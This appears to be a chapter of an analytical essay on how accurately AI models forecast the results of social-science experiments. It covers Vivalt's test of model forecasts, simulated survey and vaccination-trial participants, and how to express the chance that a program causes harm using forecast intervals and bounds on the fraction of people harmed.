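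*Predicting Social Science Results* (Evans, Imai and Toussaert, 2025), a review of 104 papers that include human forecasts, describes a study in which researchers handed in "lost" wallets around the world and counted how many reached their owners. On average, economists predicted that people would return 69% of the wallets with no money and 66% of those with $94. People actually returned 39% and 66%. Even the average forecast therefore got the direction of the effect wrong, because economists expected a large sum to make people slightly less honest, but it raised the return rate by 27 points.

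### Turning trial plans into questions

Vivalt started from studies that economists had registered before reporting their results. Most were in the American Economic Association's registry of trials, and a few were on the Open Science Framework, a research archive used in many fields. Some studies had a full analysis plan, while others had only a registration entry describing the treatment, the outcomes and how people were assigned. The questions about each study were based only on these documents, because questions written with knowledge of the results could reveal them.

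Each question specifies the groups to compare, the outcome and the unit. One question, from a study of an online shop, is how much eight treatment groups combined will differ from a control group in the probability that a visitor buys something, in percentage points. The models received the question and the study's documents, and forecast an average effect and a range. After the results came out, Vivalt matched each question to the corresponding estimate in the paper and converted the forecast and the result into standard deviations. She dropped questions without a close enough match or with results she could not convert.

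The models' makers report different knowledge cutoffs, so the question sets differed. Three older models could be tested on results released from January 2026 onward, which gave 1,459 questions from 36 papers. GPT-6 Astra, whose cutoff is April 30, 2026, could be tested only on results from May onward, which left 862 questions from 21 papers. These later questions allow a direct comparison because every model could be tested on them.

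Of the 862 questions, 319 came from a study of newspaper subscriptions in Brazil and 275 from one on how nursing homes choose whom to admit, while several papers supplied just one question each. Vivalt therefore gave each paper equal weight in her main results. With this weighting, GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error is 47% lower than that of a zero forecast. It is 36% lower when every question counts equally, so the overall finding does not depend on the weighting.

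### Keeping the results away from the models

A paper's findings can become public long before its release, because economists discuss their results at seminars and in interviews. After selecting papers by date, Vivalt searched for earlier disclosures in companion papers, conference programs, authors' websites and the press. If one finding might have been disclosed, she excluded the whole paper. She excluded one study of risk scores in child-protection investigations because an author had described a finding to the media, even though the author hadn't mentioned the experiment and may have been describing a different one.

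The models forecast without internet access, and Vivalt asked them to report any result they remembered. They reported none for the papers that passed her search, but they recognized some results from papers she had excluded. Asking models what they remember can therefore detect contamination, but it may miss some, because a model may use something it has read without recognizing the source.

Vivalt also checked whether a few leaked results could explain the models' success. If a model had seen some of the results, its forecasts for those papers should be unusually accurate. She therefore removed the papers each model had forecast best, one by one, up to half the sample. On the remaining papers, every model still did better than a forecaster who used the average effect in the other papers.

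Results may also have leaked through the documents themselves. The nursing-home plan included results from a pilot, with gaps of 15, 11 and 20 percentage points between racial groups, and the Brazilian plan reported how many people had used their newspaper coupons. The researchers studying an AI tutor posted an updated plan in May 2026 with data on how much pupils had used the tutor, and Vivalt removed those data. She can't fully rule out that some researchers revised their plans after seeing results.

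Excluding every paper with pilot findings, removed statistics or made-up example numbers leaves 16 papers and 235 questions. The table gives mean squared errors for both samples.

| Forecaster | All 21 papers | 16 papers after exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 | 0.025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.023 | 0.027 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.023 | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.023 | 0.028 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.024 | 0.028 |
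| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 | 0.036 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 | 0.042 |
| Always predicting zero | 0.040 | 0.049 |

All the errors rise after the exclusions, including those of the two simple rules, but GPT-6 Astra's advantage over a zero forecast stays at about half. The pilot findings therefore do not explain its success. An official considering a new program may also have pilot data, so a test that lets the forecaster use them may still be fair.

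### How close the forecasts came

GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 SD. Its mean error was nearly twice as large, at 0.098 SD, because it missed some results by a wide margin. Its root mean squared error, which gives large misses extra weight, was about 0.15 SD, compared with 0.20 SD for always predicting zero effect. That is a low standard, but many forecasters would do worse because they expect large benefits from programs that do nothing.

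Part of the error comes from the trials, because their estimates differ from the true effects by chance. Vivalt adjusted for this by subtracting the average squared standard error from the mean squared error. For the 19 papers that allowed the calculation, this lowered GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error from 0.024 to 0.015. Its forecasts were therefore typically about 0.12 SD from the true effect, twice the average effect in the 141 education trials.

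The models' forecasts exaggerated differences between results much less than human forecasts do. When GPT-6 Astra predicted that one result would be 0.10 SD higher than another, the actual difference averaged about 0.086 SD, so its forecasts need only slight shrinkage.

Vivalt also compared the models with a more demanding rule, the weighted average of similar studies that she had applied to her older collection from developing countries. Effects in the older studies were larger, so she scaled them down to match those in the new ones. The rule's mean squared error was 0.035, compared with 0.021 for GPT-6 Astra, but the two figures come from different studies, and chance could explain the gap (p = 0.12). The comparison suggests that the model may do as well as an average of past trials, which is useful for programs that have no past trials to average.

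The models gave similar forecasts when asked again. Forecasts from two runs of the same request correlated at 0.97 on average, and GPT-6 Astra's changed by about 0.01 SD. As with direction questions, a stable answer may still be wrong. Vivalt asked the models to start from similar past studies or to consider several scenarios, but neither consistently improved accuracy. More reasoning effort didn't consistently help either.

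For five of the six models, the 80% predictive intervals were about the right width. They contained between 74.7% and 82.9% of the results, and chance could explain the differences from 80%. GPT-5.1's intervals contained only 65.3%, so they were too narrow. Results within a paper are related, so the test is less precise than its hundreds of questions would suggest. A model that is wrong about a program may miss on dozens of outcomes at once. With 21 papers, it would be hard to tell 80% coverage from 70%.

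The models' errors also tended to be larger when their intervals were wider, so the width of an interval was a useful guide to which forecasts to doubt. Among the platform's human forecasters, higher confidence tended to go with larger errors. The two measures aren't the same, since people rated their own confidence and the models gave ranges, but an official could learn something about a forecast's reliability from a model's range that they could not learn from a colleague's tone of voice.

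### Whether the forecasts would have caught harm

Neither the paper nor its appendix reports how accurate the models were on negative results. The main measures of error all combine gains and losses of every size, so the models could score well even if they had missed most of the losses.

A forecaster could have a small average error without knowing anything about individual programs, as the education trials illustrate. By the earlier estimate, their true effects average 0.04 SD with a spread of 0.06 SD, and the standard error of a typical trial is about 0.077 SD. If a forecaster predicted 0.04 SD for every program, the results would differ from the forecast with an SD of √(0.06² + 0.077²), or 0.098. The average distance from the center of a bell curve is about 0.8 SDs, so the average error would be 0.078 SD. This is smaller than GPT-6 Astra's average error of 0.098 SD, though the two figures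 concern different studies.

Suppose a skilled forecaster can predict half of the variance in true effects. The average error would fall only from 0.078 to 0.070 SD, because most of the remaining error comes from chance in the trials. Yet this forecaster would predict a loss for about 17 programs in 100, and those 17 would include about 70% of the programs that truly lower scores by more than 0.05 SD. The first forecaster would flag none of them. An official who saw only the average errors would have little idea that only the second forecaster was useful for avoiding harm.

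GPT-6 Astra's forecasts were much more accurate than the average effect in other papers, so unlike the first forecaster's, they must have contained some information about which effects would be larger. The published figures don't show whether it was as accurate on losses as on gains, or whether it only distinguished large benefits from small ones and recognized no losses.

One serious mistake hardly changes a model's average error across many programs. In Tennessee, being offered a pre-K place lowered sixth-grade math scores by 0.178 SD. If a model had predicted a gain of 0.05 SD, its error would have been 0.228 SD, which would add only about 0.002 SD to its mean error across 100 equally weighted programs.

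As with EconCausal, even a table of accuracy by sign would not show how well harm was predicted, because a negative effect isn't always harmful. One study in the sample tested a ban on buying sugary drinks with US food assistance, meant to reduce purchases of those drinks, and another tested whether conversations with an AI reduce loneliness. The sample of 36 papers would also contain only one to four harmful programs if 3% to 10% of programs do harm.

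Most of the studies also have little to do with social programs. By a generous count, seven of the 21 papers available to GPT-6 Astra test something like a social program, such as an AI tutor in schools or a savings scheme in Kenya, and those seven supply fewer than 60 of the 862 questions. The other papers cover subjects such as newspaper subscriptions, patent drafting and attitudes to large companies. The model's good record is mostly evidence of how well it forecasts economics experiments in general, and it may do better or worse on trials of mentoring, policing or early education.

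Well-documented studies may also be easier to forecast. Vivalt found that errors tended to be smaller for studies with longer descriptions, once she accounted for where the study was registered, though the pattern varied between models. A longer plan may give a model more useful information, or teams that write long plans may run more predictable experiments. Officials often have only a page or two about a proposed program, so they should expect larger errors than Vivalt found. They may be able to reduce these errors by describing who will deliver the program, who will receive it and what they would get otherwise.

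A research plan usually explains why the researchers expect the treatment to work, so it may mislead a model about programs that do harm. A model that follows the researchers' reasoning will be right about most programs with some benefit, but wrong when the reasoning is wrong. A plan for the first trial of Scared Straight, for example, might well have described how meeting prisoners would deter teenagers from crime. Vivalt's study doesn't test how much the models depend on such expectations. One way to test this would be to remove the researchers' hypotheses from the plans and see whether the forecasts change.

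The screening may also have made harm rarer in the sample. Vivalt excluded any study whose findings might have leaked, and surprising results are more likely to reach a newspaper or a seminar before the paper is out. This was the right choice for preventing contamination, but the remaining results may be less surprising than those officials will encounter.

### When a forecast only has to beat a guess

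Vivalt acknowledges that forecasting effects may look like a step backwards, since economists turned to trials to escape the biases of weaker evidence. She replies that trials do not always exist and sometimes cannot be run, and that a good forecast may then improve on the less informed beliefs people would otherwise use. This is a reasonable standard when someone has to decide anyway. Whether AI forecasts meet it depends on how they compare with human forecasts.

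Her study can't be used to answer that because it has no human forecasts for the same questions. There is little earlier evidence. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 119 human experts on one large experiment about emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation between forecasts and results was 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for the experts' average, but only 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5. Correlation measures whether larger forecasts go with larger effects. Adding 0.20 SD to every forecast wouldn't change it, even if that turned every predicted loss into a gain, so it can't show which forecaster would be better at foreseeing harm.

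AI models do well at other kinds of forecasting. Vivalt cites a July 2026 analysis in which the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that they had probably matched "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records, on ForecastBench, a test about future events. Predicting a program's effect differs from predicting an election or a price, because a forecaster never observes what would have happened without the program. Still, given this result and the models' well-scaled forecasts and mostly well-calibrated ranges, a current model is likely to be more accurate on average than one official guessing alone. It is less clear that a model is more accurate than the average forecast of ten academics, which an agency could collect in a week.

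Vivalt's reply is strongest when nobody can run a trial in time and no good trial of a similar program exists. A government that has to design emergency payments within a month can't wait for a two-year experiment, and a forecast is better than relying on whoever is most confident. The reply is weaker when useful evidence already exists. By the time Scared Straight spread across the United States, a small trial in Michigan had found that prison tours made things worse. A forecast that ignored this trial would have been a worse guide than the trial, even if it was better than intuition.

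A forecast also has to reduce the errors that lead to bad decisions. Suppose an official believes that a program will help a great deal, and a model predicts a gain of 0.05 SD, when the program actually does harm. The model is closer to the truth, but either prediction would lead the official to approve the program. The forecast could make the outcome worse if the official trusts its precise number enough to skip a pilot or expand the program faster. And if the official usually does nothing when uncertain, a forecast of a small benefit might lead them to start a harmful program.

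Vivalt also suggests using forecasts to decide which trials to run, concentrating on programs where the model is uncertain and a result could change the decision. She found that ranking the questions by the 90th percentile of a model's forecast range instead of its average forecast would replace between 21% and 40% of the questions in the top tenth. Ranking this way favors programs that might turn out very well. An official worried about harm could instead look for programs whose range extends furthest below zero, though part of that range reflects chance in the trial rather than possible harm.

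Using a forecast to decide which programs to test is safer than using it to approve a program, because a trial can correct the model's mistakes. But if the model confidently and wrongly predicts that a program will help, officials would see no need to test it. An agency could guard against this by testing some programs chosen at random, and by always testing those that would be hardest to undo, whatever the model predicts.

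## Simulated participants compared with real ones

Vivalt asked her models directly for the size of an effect. Other researchers have a model play the people in a trial, then calculate the effect from its answers. In survey experiments, these simulated participants have predicted which effects would be larger about as well as groups of human forecasters. In two vaccination trials, they did no better than assuming that nothing worked. There is also little evidence that they can identify the people a program would harm, although showing who would gain and who would lose seems to be their advantage over a single forecast.

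### How a simulation produces an effect

The researcher starts with a profile of each person, which may contain only age, sex and party or may include a real participant's answers to hundreds of questions. The model receives the profile, a description of the treatment or control condition, and the question that measures the outcome. It answers as if it were that person, or gives the probability of each possible answer. The researcher then averages the replies under each condition and subtracts the control average from the treatment average. If simulated Swedes have an average vaccination probability of 0.76 with a $24 payment and 0.71 without one, the simulated effect is 5 percentage points.

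A model can also answer for the same person both with and without an intervention, which no real participant can do. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) lists this as an advantage of the method, along with the chance to study harmful interventions without hurting anyone. An official could try a program like Scared Straight on a thousand simulated teenagers and count those it made worse, which would be very useful if they reacted to a prison visit as real teenagers do.

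### Seventy survey experiments

The most encouraging evidence comes from experiments in which people read a message or a scenario and then answer questions about it. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 pre-registered experiments of this kind, all with nationally representative samples of Americans. They had GPT-4 answer as a range of Americans would and compared the simulated effects with the real ones. Across the 476 effects in their working paper, the correlation was 0.85. For studies that were unpublished when the model's training data ended, it was 0.90, so recall of published results can't explain the correlation.

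Nature published the final version in 2026, with Ashokkumar as lead author. It covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants, and the correlation was again strong, including for studies that were not public at the model's knowledge cutoff. GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. According to Bickley, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology who wrote a commentary on the study, combining the model's predictions with human forecasts gave better results than either alone.

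The simulated effects, however, were about twice as large as the real ones. Such exaggeration can make predictions less accurate than assuming no effect, even when the correlation is high. Suppose the real and simulated effects both average zero and correlate at 0.85, but the simulated ones are spread twice as widely, with a variance of 4 rather than 1. The simulation's mean squared error is then 1 + 4 − 2 × 2 × 0.85, or 1.6, while predicting no effect every time would give an error of 1. Halving every simulated effect reduces the error to 0.3, but a researcher needs trials with known results to find this correction.

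Correlations were lower in a second collection of 15 megastudies, large experiments that test many treatments at once, usually on the same outcome. The model predicted the 606 effects in these studies about as well as pooled expert forecasts did.

Other work on text-based experiments also finds that simulations often get the direction of an effect right. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024) reran scenario experiments from psychology and management with GPT-4, and reproduced the direction and significance of 76% of the main effects. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) simulated three experiments on foreign-policy judgment with GPT-4o. The simulation matched the human result in all three when people decided alone, and got the direction right in five of six comparisons when they decided in groups.

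However, the foreign-policy experiments are an easy test. One tests among the best-known findings in psychology, that people take more risks when a choice is described in terms of lives lost rather than lives saved. Zhu and colleagues propose using simulations to decide which treatments are worth testing on people, and their evidence supports that modest use.

### Two trials with vaccination records

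Officials usually want to know what people will do rather than what they will say. In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) tested simulations against two field trials that encouraged COVID-19 vaccination and used official records to check the outcome. The Swedish trial assigned 8,286 adults individually to a control condition or one of five treatments, including a payment of 200 kronor (about $24) for getting vaccinated. The Ghanaian trial assigned whole villages to short videos, some of which promised cash worth about $3 or $10.

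Batistoni and colleagues used GPT-4o and four open models from the OLMo 2 and Qwen3 families. They tested the open models as released and after fine-tuning, which is extra training on chosen data. One training set contained 87,680 records from eight other vaccination experiments and six surveys. The other was a "pilot", a random fifth of the participants or villages in the trial being predicted. They also trained each model on the first set and then on the pilot. They scored all predictions on a separate 60% of each trial.

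Without the pilot, the simulations were poor. The open models as released missed the vaccination rate in some groups by as much as 75 percentage points. One of them predicted that about 2% of people would get vaccinated in every Swedish group. Training on the related studies removed the largest of these errors but made the predicted effect of the Swedish payment much more erratic:

| Model | As released | Tuned on related studies | Tuned on the pilot | Tuned on both |
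|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.2 | 8.1 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.5 | 45.1 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7 | 20.0 | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 8.4 | −5.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.2 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

Among the real participants, the payment raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points. The released models' estimates of that effect look tolerable. But for another treatment, which asked people to think up arguments for vaccination, three of the four open models put the effect at between 24 and 43 points, compared with 0.5 points among the real participants.

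The models tuned on related studies reacted too strongly to how each treatment was worded. For three of the four models, wording accounted for 61% to 72% of the variation in predictions, whereas the treatments accounted for 0.2% of the variation in what real people did. The related studies also contained little evidence about the effect of money. Only two measured how cash affected observed behavior. One found a gain of 1 point, and the other had a labeling error in the training data that made cash seem harmful.

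Tuning the models on the pilot made the simulations look much better. Most of the predicted vaccination rates then differed from the real ones by no more than chance could explain. But the models had reproduced the pilot's results, including those due to chance. Among the pilot's Swedish participants, the vaccination rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher with the payment than without it, and the models' estimates of the effect ranged from 1.6 to 2.8 points.

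The Ghanaian pilot was worse, because it had only ten or eleven villages per group. It showed the larger cash offer lowering vaccination by 6.9 points, but the 60% of the trial used for scoring showed a rise of 11.2 points. That rise is uncertain, because it falls to about zero when the remaining fifth of the trial is added. The models learned which village names in the prompt went with high vaccination rates in the pilot, which helped little with villages they had not seen.

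Across the five Swedish treatments, the pilot-tuned models had a typical error (root mean squared error) of 2.3 to 3.0 points. Predicting no effect for every treatment gave an error of 2.3 points, and using the effects measured in the pilot as predictions gave 1.7. In Ghana, the models' errors ranged from 6.1 to 13.3 points, compared with 10.2 for predicting no effect.

The trials' own estimates are imprecise, so these comparisons can't show that the models learned nothing. Even someone who knew the true effects could have missed the Swedish estimates by up to 3.5 points and the Ghanaian ones by up to 14.3. The models' predictions also followed the pilot's mistakes, which is better evidence against them. Batistoni and colleagues also fitted ordinary regressions to the same training data. The tuned models beat the regressions in one of 72 comparisons and lost in 26, with no clear difference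 in the rest.

Statistical methods can safely add simulated people to a small trial to make its estimates more precise, using the real participants to correct the model's errors. In Sweden, this improved precision by at most as much as adding 15% more real participants, or about 250 people. A regression on four survey questions about vaccines did nearly as well. In Ghana, there was no detectable gain, but spreading the same number of real participants over more villages would have cut the standard error by 31% to 41%.

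### Why the two sets of results differ

One difference is whether a study measures what people say or what they do. In a survey experiment, the treatment is a text, so the model receives the same treatment as the participants, and the outcome is an answer given minutes later. But whether someone in rural Ghana gets vaccinated within weeks of watching a video may depend on how far away the clinic is or what the neighbors do. In the Ghanaian data, vaccination was strongly clustered by village, and nothing in the participants' profiles indicated which villages would have high rates.

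The tasks in the two studies also differ in difficulty, because ranking hundreds of effects from many fields is easier than telling apart five small ones in a single trial. If a simulation typically misses by 3.7 points and the real effects have an SD of 6 points, its predictions will correlate with them at about 0.85. If the real effects have an SD of 2 points, as they nearly do in the Swedish trial, the same errors give a correlation of about 0.47. This may be one reason correlations are lower in the megastudies, where many treatments are tested on the same outcome. An official choosing between three versions of a program faces a problem more like the one in the Swedish trial.

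Accuracy also depends partly on the choice of model. In Sweden, GPT-4o came much closer to the real result than the small open models in the vaccination study. But in Ghana it predicted that the smaller cash offer would lower vaccination by 5.5 points, when the offer actually raised vaccination by 13.3. GPT-4o may also have seen the published Swedish results, since its estimate of 4.2 points is closer to the published figure than to the 4.7 points measured among the people it was scored on. Exposure alone doesn't guarantee accuracy, since neither OLMo model reproduced the Swedish results even though OLMo 2's public training data contain the paper.

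All these models are well behind GPT-6 Astra, which made the most accurate of Vivalt's direct forecasts. A newer model would probably simulate people better, but it would be a mistake to assume so for a particular trial without comparing its predicted effects with real ones.

### Realistic answers and correct effects

Researchers often check a simulation by comparing its answers with those of real people, which takes only a survey and is cheaper than a trial. This check can miss errors in a policy's estimated effect, because an effect is a difference between two averages, and a simulation can get both averages nearly right and the difference wrong. Suppose 70% of people get vaccinated without a payment and 73% with one. A simulation that gives 50% and 53% is 20 points too low on both rates but has the right effect. One that gives 72% and 71% is within two points on both, but it would lead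 an official to conclude that payments reduce vaccination.

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, simulated 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment on 11 ways of changing views and behavior on climate change. They used GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, which are all small and now old. On a 100-point scale, the simulated answers differed from the real person's by 24 to 26 points on average. Two ordinary regressions were off by 23 to 24 points, so the models were nearly as realistic by this measure. But the models' estimates of the treatment effects were off by about 9 points on average, twice as much as the regressions'.

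Across countries, the correlation between errors in imitating people's answers and errors in predicting the effects of messages was only 0.10. A researcher who knows that a model imitates Chileans well therefore knows almost nothing about whether it can predict how a message will affect them.

Choosing a simulation for its realism could make its estimates of treatment effects less accurate. Li and Ji picked prompts using only people who had received no treatment, as a researcher would have to do before a trial. The prompt that gave the most realistic answers showed the model how real people similar to the simulated participant had replied. That prompt increased the error in the estimated effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions of environmental action, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

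A different prompt, which asked the models to reason from a person's values to their beliefs and then their actions, reduced the error in eight of the nine models. Choosing prompts by how realistic their simulated participants were would not have reliably identified this one. With this prompt, one model's simulated beliefs and actions correlated at 0.75, compared with 0.11 among real people.

The last two figures also help explain why behavior is harder to simulate than opinion. Many people who worry about the climate do little about it, but the simulated people mostly acted on their beliefs. A model that makes this mistake about a social program will predict that teenagers who say prison frightened them will stop breaking the law.

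A related shortcut is to validate a simulation on some experiments and then treat simulated and human participants as interchangeable in similar ones. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) treats this as a heuristic. The vaccination trials show that a model can be accurate in one country and inaccurate in another. After tuning on related studies, Qwen3 32B had a typical error of 1.1 points on the Ghanaian effects, the lowest of any model, but 17.6 points on the Swedish ones.

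### Whether simulation can show who would be harmed

The Swedish trial shows why it is harder to identify the people a program would hurt than to predict what people will do, even though a simulation produces an answer for every person. After tuning on the pilot, all four open models predicted to some extent who would get vaccinated, with squared errors 15% to 17% lower than if they had given everyone in a group the same probability. They learned this from answers to four questions about attitudes to vaccines, and a regression on those answers did equally well.

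But someone with a favorable attitude is likely to get vaccinated whether or not anyone pays, so predicting that correctly doesn't show whether the payment changes the person's decision. Missing the payment's effect also barely changes a model's score for individual predictions. If a payment raises the vaccination rate from 70% to 75% and a model predicts no rise, its average squared error in the paid group goes up by only 0.05², or 0.0025. The pilot-tuned models could therefore be the best at predicting individuals while underestimating the effect of the payment.

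The most detailed simulations are digital twins, each built to imitate one person. Peng and colleagues built theirs from US panel members' answers to 500 questions, which took almost two and a half hours to answer on average. They then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins, using GPT-4.1 to simulate the twins. On a 100-point scale, the twins' answers would be about 25 points away from the person's own, and random answers would be 37 points away. People who answer the same questions twice differ from themselves by about 18 points, although that figure comes from a different set of questions.

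Twins that knew only a person's demographic details, such as age, income and party, were about as close as twins given more information. The extra information did help tell people apart. With it, the average correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was about 0.2. A standard machine-learning method would have needed real answers from about 180 participants in each new study to match that, but a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. Gupta (2026) likewise reports in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* that twins do not yet reproduce the views of the individuals they are modeled on.

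The twins' mistakes would make harm hard to see. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of 164 outcomes, so they would tend to miss unusual reactions. They were also less accurate for people with less education and lower incomes, whom many social programs serve.

Simulated people can be too alike within a group and too different between groups. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that simulated survey respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal. In the vaccination trials, three of the four open models, as released, predicted that vaccination would rise steeply with income and education, a pattern largely absent from the real data. An advisor that relied on such simulations might warn of harm to one group because of a stereotype, and overlook members of another group who differ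 from the rest.

Hewitt and colleagues checked their predictions separately for different demographic groups. Bickley reports that the published study found them broadly accurate, and somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. This is reassuring about average effects within each group, but it does not show that a model can predict differences between groups. If a message raises support by 4 points among both men and women, a model that predicts 4 points for everyone will be right about both groups, even if it could not predict a difference where one existed.

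The closest test of such differences is the GPT-4 replication of experiments in psychology and management. It reproduced only 47% of the interactions, which are effects that depend on something else, such as a second treatment or a trait of the person. A program that helps younger children and harms older ones has this kind of effect. Interactions are also harder to reproduce with real people, so part of the shortfall may come from the original studies.

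There is even less evidence on harmful treatments. The published survey study tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to reduce people's intention to get vaccinated. Bickley concludes that a model could help someone choose the most damaging messages from a set, even if it would refuse to write them. But posts that argue against vaccination are meant to discourage people, whereas an official needs warning about programs that everyone expects to help.

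In the vaccination trials, two treatments had negative estimates: a health video in Ghana (−3.2 points) and sending no reminders in Sweden (−2.1 points). The four models tuned on the pilot predicted gains in seven of eight predictions for these treatments. After tuning on both kinds of data, they predicted gains in three of eight. Neither real effect was statistically distinguishable from zero, so it would be unfair to count the predicted gains as missed harms.

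In another, more worrying experiment, Li and Ji rewrote three of the climate messages to argue the opposite position. The simulated effects on belief and policy support generally fell, as they should have, but the effects on action rose for some edits and fell for others. If a model's predictions of behavior don't change reliably when a message's argument is reversed, they are unlikely to reveal that a well-meant message will have the opposite of its intended effect.

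A trial can't fully verify even an excellent simulation, because the average effect it measures doesn't show what fraction of people were harmed. If employment rose by 5 points in a trial, one simulation could match that result with nobody losing work, and another could match it with 10 people in every hundred losing work. Researchers can check the predicted average effect for people over 50, or for those with little schooling, but they can't check a simulated twin's prediction that the program would harm one particular person.

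Long programs pose a further difficulty that none of these studies tested. A simulated participant reports what a similar real person would say, and people in harmful programs have often spoken well of them. Most of the men who answered McCord's questionnaire said that their counselors had helped. An accurate simulation of those men would say the same, so improving the simulation would only make the wrong answer more convincing. To predict whether boys with counselors would end up with more convictions, a model would need information about how such programs affect lives over decades, which no profile of a ten-year-old contains.

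Before a trial, an agency can still use simulated participants to help choose between wordings of a letter or find questions that people would misunderstand. If a simulation suggests that one group might do worse, the agency can make sure the trial recruits enough of that group to test this. The agency should be more cautious about acting on a simulation that shows no harm. A trial can correct false alarms caused by exaggerated effects and stereotypes, but if the simulation misses a harm, nobody has a reason to look for it.

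## How an advisor should state the risk of harm

An advisor has to state its forecast in words an official can act on. The usual summary is the average effect, which hides the risk of harm. A program forecast to raise test scores by 0.05 SD may still have a one-in-six chance of lowering them. An advisor can work out that chance with simple arithmetic, but it can often give only a wide range for the share of people a program would leave worse off, however good the data.

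### Why officials need a range

The economist Charles Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for exact predictions that rest on weak data and unsupported assumptions. *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (Manski 2018) gives the example of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which predicts how bills would change the US federal budget. In 2010 the CBO predicted that the Affordable Care Act and a companion bill would cut deficits by $138 billion over ten years. In 2017 it predicted that partly repealing the act would cut them by $337 billion. It gave no numerical range for either prediction. But another economist had written in 1996 that an honest forecast of how a tax change affects revenue could often be half or twice the published figure.

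Manski knows of no systematic research showing that policymakers can't cope with uncertainty, and he finds little support for the idea in psychology, since people vary widely in how they deal with it. The usual objection to ranges is that decision makers want one number. In a VoxEU column, Manski retells a story about an economist who gave President Lyndon Johnson a forecast as a range. Johnson supposedly answered, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." A former CBO director told Manski that Congress would be highly displeased to receive ranges.

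The reply is right that some uses require a single answer. The United States divides House seats among the states by population, so it needs one count for each state, and an official has to either approve a program or turn it down. But an advisor can give both a best estimate and a range. Manski suggests that the CBO publish the 10th and 90th percentiles of its forecast, the same two percentiles that Vivalt asked her models for.

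Leaving out the range also discourages officials from testing the program. If they are certain it will raise scores by 0.05 SD, they have no reason to run a trial or keep a comparison group. Certainty on both sides makes debate harder too. *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026) criticizes the American climate debate for "dueling certitudes", contradictory predictions that each side treats as established. A debate about pre-K can have the same problem when one side cites Perry Preschool and the other cites Tennessee.

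### From a forecast to a chance of harm

Suppose a state is considering an after-school math program for 13-year-olds. An AI advisor forecasts that a trial would find a gain of 0.05 SD after a year, with an 80% interval from −0.04 to 0.14. If the forecast follows a bell curve, an 80% interval extends 1.28 standard deviations either side of the mean, so the forecast's standard deviation is 0.09/1.28, or 0.070. Zero lies 0.05/0.070, or 0.71, standard deviations below the mean, and 24% of a bell curve lies below that point. So the forecast gives a 24% chance that the trial will find a negative effect.

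The chance that the program's true effect is to lower scores is smaller, because a trial's result also depends on luck. Vivalt prompted the models to allow for both this luck and uncertainty about the program. If the trial has 800 children in each group, its standard error is 0.05 SD. Subtracting the variance due to luck from the variance of the predicted result gives 0.070² − 0.05², or 0.0024, so the true effect has a standard deviation of about 0.049. Zero is then 1.01 standard deviations below the mean, and the chance of a negative effect falls to about 16%.

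An official deciding whether to adopt the program needs the 16% chance that it does harm. The 24% chance of a negative trial result is useful later, for interpreting a disappointing trial. Given the gap between the two, at least a third of negative results would come from programs that actually help. The official also has to ask whether the advisor's interval describes the true effect or a trial's result, because subtracting sampling error from an interval that already describes the true effect would make the program look safer than it is.

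The size of the loss also matters. If the math program lowers scores, the average loss is only about 0.026 SD. The chance of a loss greater than 0.05 SD is about 2%. An official should compare this 2%, not the 16%, with the earlier starting estimate of 3% to 10%, because that estimate covered only harm large enough to matter. An advisor whose forecast is more favorable than the base rate should explain why this program is safer than most.

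The lower end of the interval is more informative about harm than the average. Suppose another program has a forecast gain of 0.07 SD and an interval from −0.10 to 0.24. An official who compared averages would choose it over the math program. But with the same sampling error, its chance of lowering scores by more than 0.05 SD is about 16%, eight times that of the math program.

One result in ten should fall below the lower end of the interval, but the interval doesn't show how far below. Very bad results are rare under the bell curve, but nobody has shown that the effects of social programs follow that curve so far from the average. Good overall coverage, which most of the models in Vivalt's test had, doesn't guarantee that the lower end is right. The advisor should therefore state how likely it considers a loss of a given size, such as 0.05 or 0.10 SD.

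### How many people a program might harm

The success rates with and without a program limit the fraction of people it could have harmed, though its average effect alone can't determine that fraction. Suppose 60% of jobseekers find work within a year without a training program and 65% find work with it. The program may have helped 5 people in every 100 and harmed nobody. Or it may have helped 40 people find work who otherwise wouldn't have, and kept 35 out of work who otherwise would have found it, which gives the same net gain of 5.

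The success rate is p0 without the program and p1 with it. The program harms people who would succeed without it but fail with it, so the fraction harmed can't exceed p0 or 1 − p1. If the success rate falls, the fraction harmed must be at least p0 − p1. It therefore lies between max(0, p0 − p1) and min(p0, 1 − p1), or between 0 and 35% in the example.

A larger trial would not narrow this range. It would measure the 60% and the 65% more precisely, but each person would still experience only one of the two conditions. As *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) explains, a trial doesn't show what outcome a person in one group would have had in the other. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that researchers can learn the exact fraction of people harmed only if, for every type of person they can distinguish, the outcome is certain in at least one of the two conditions.

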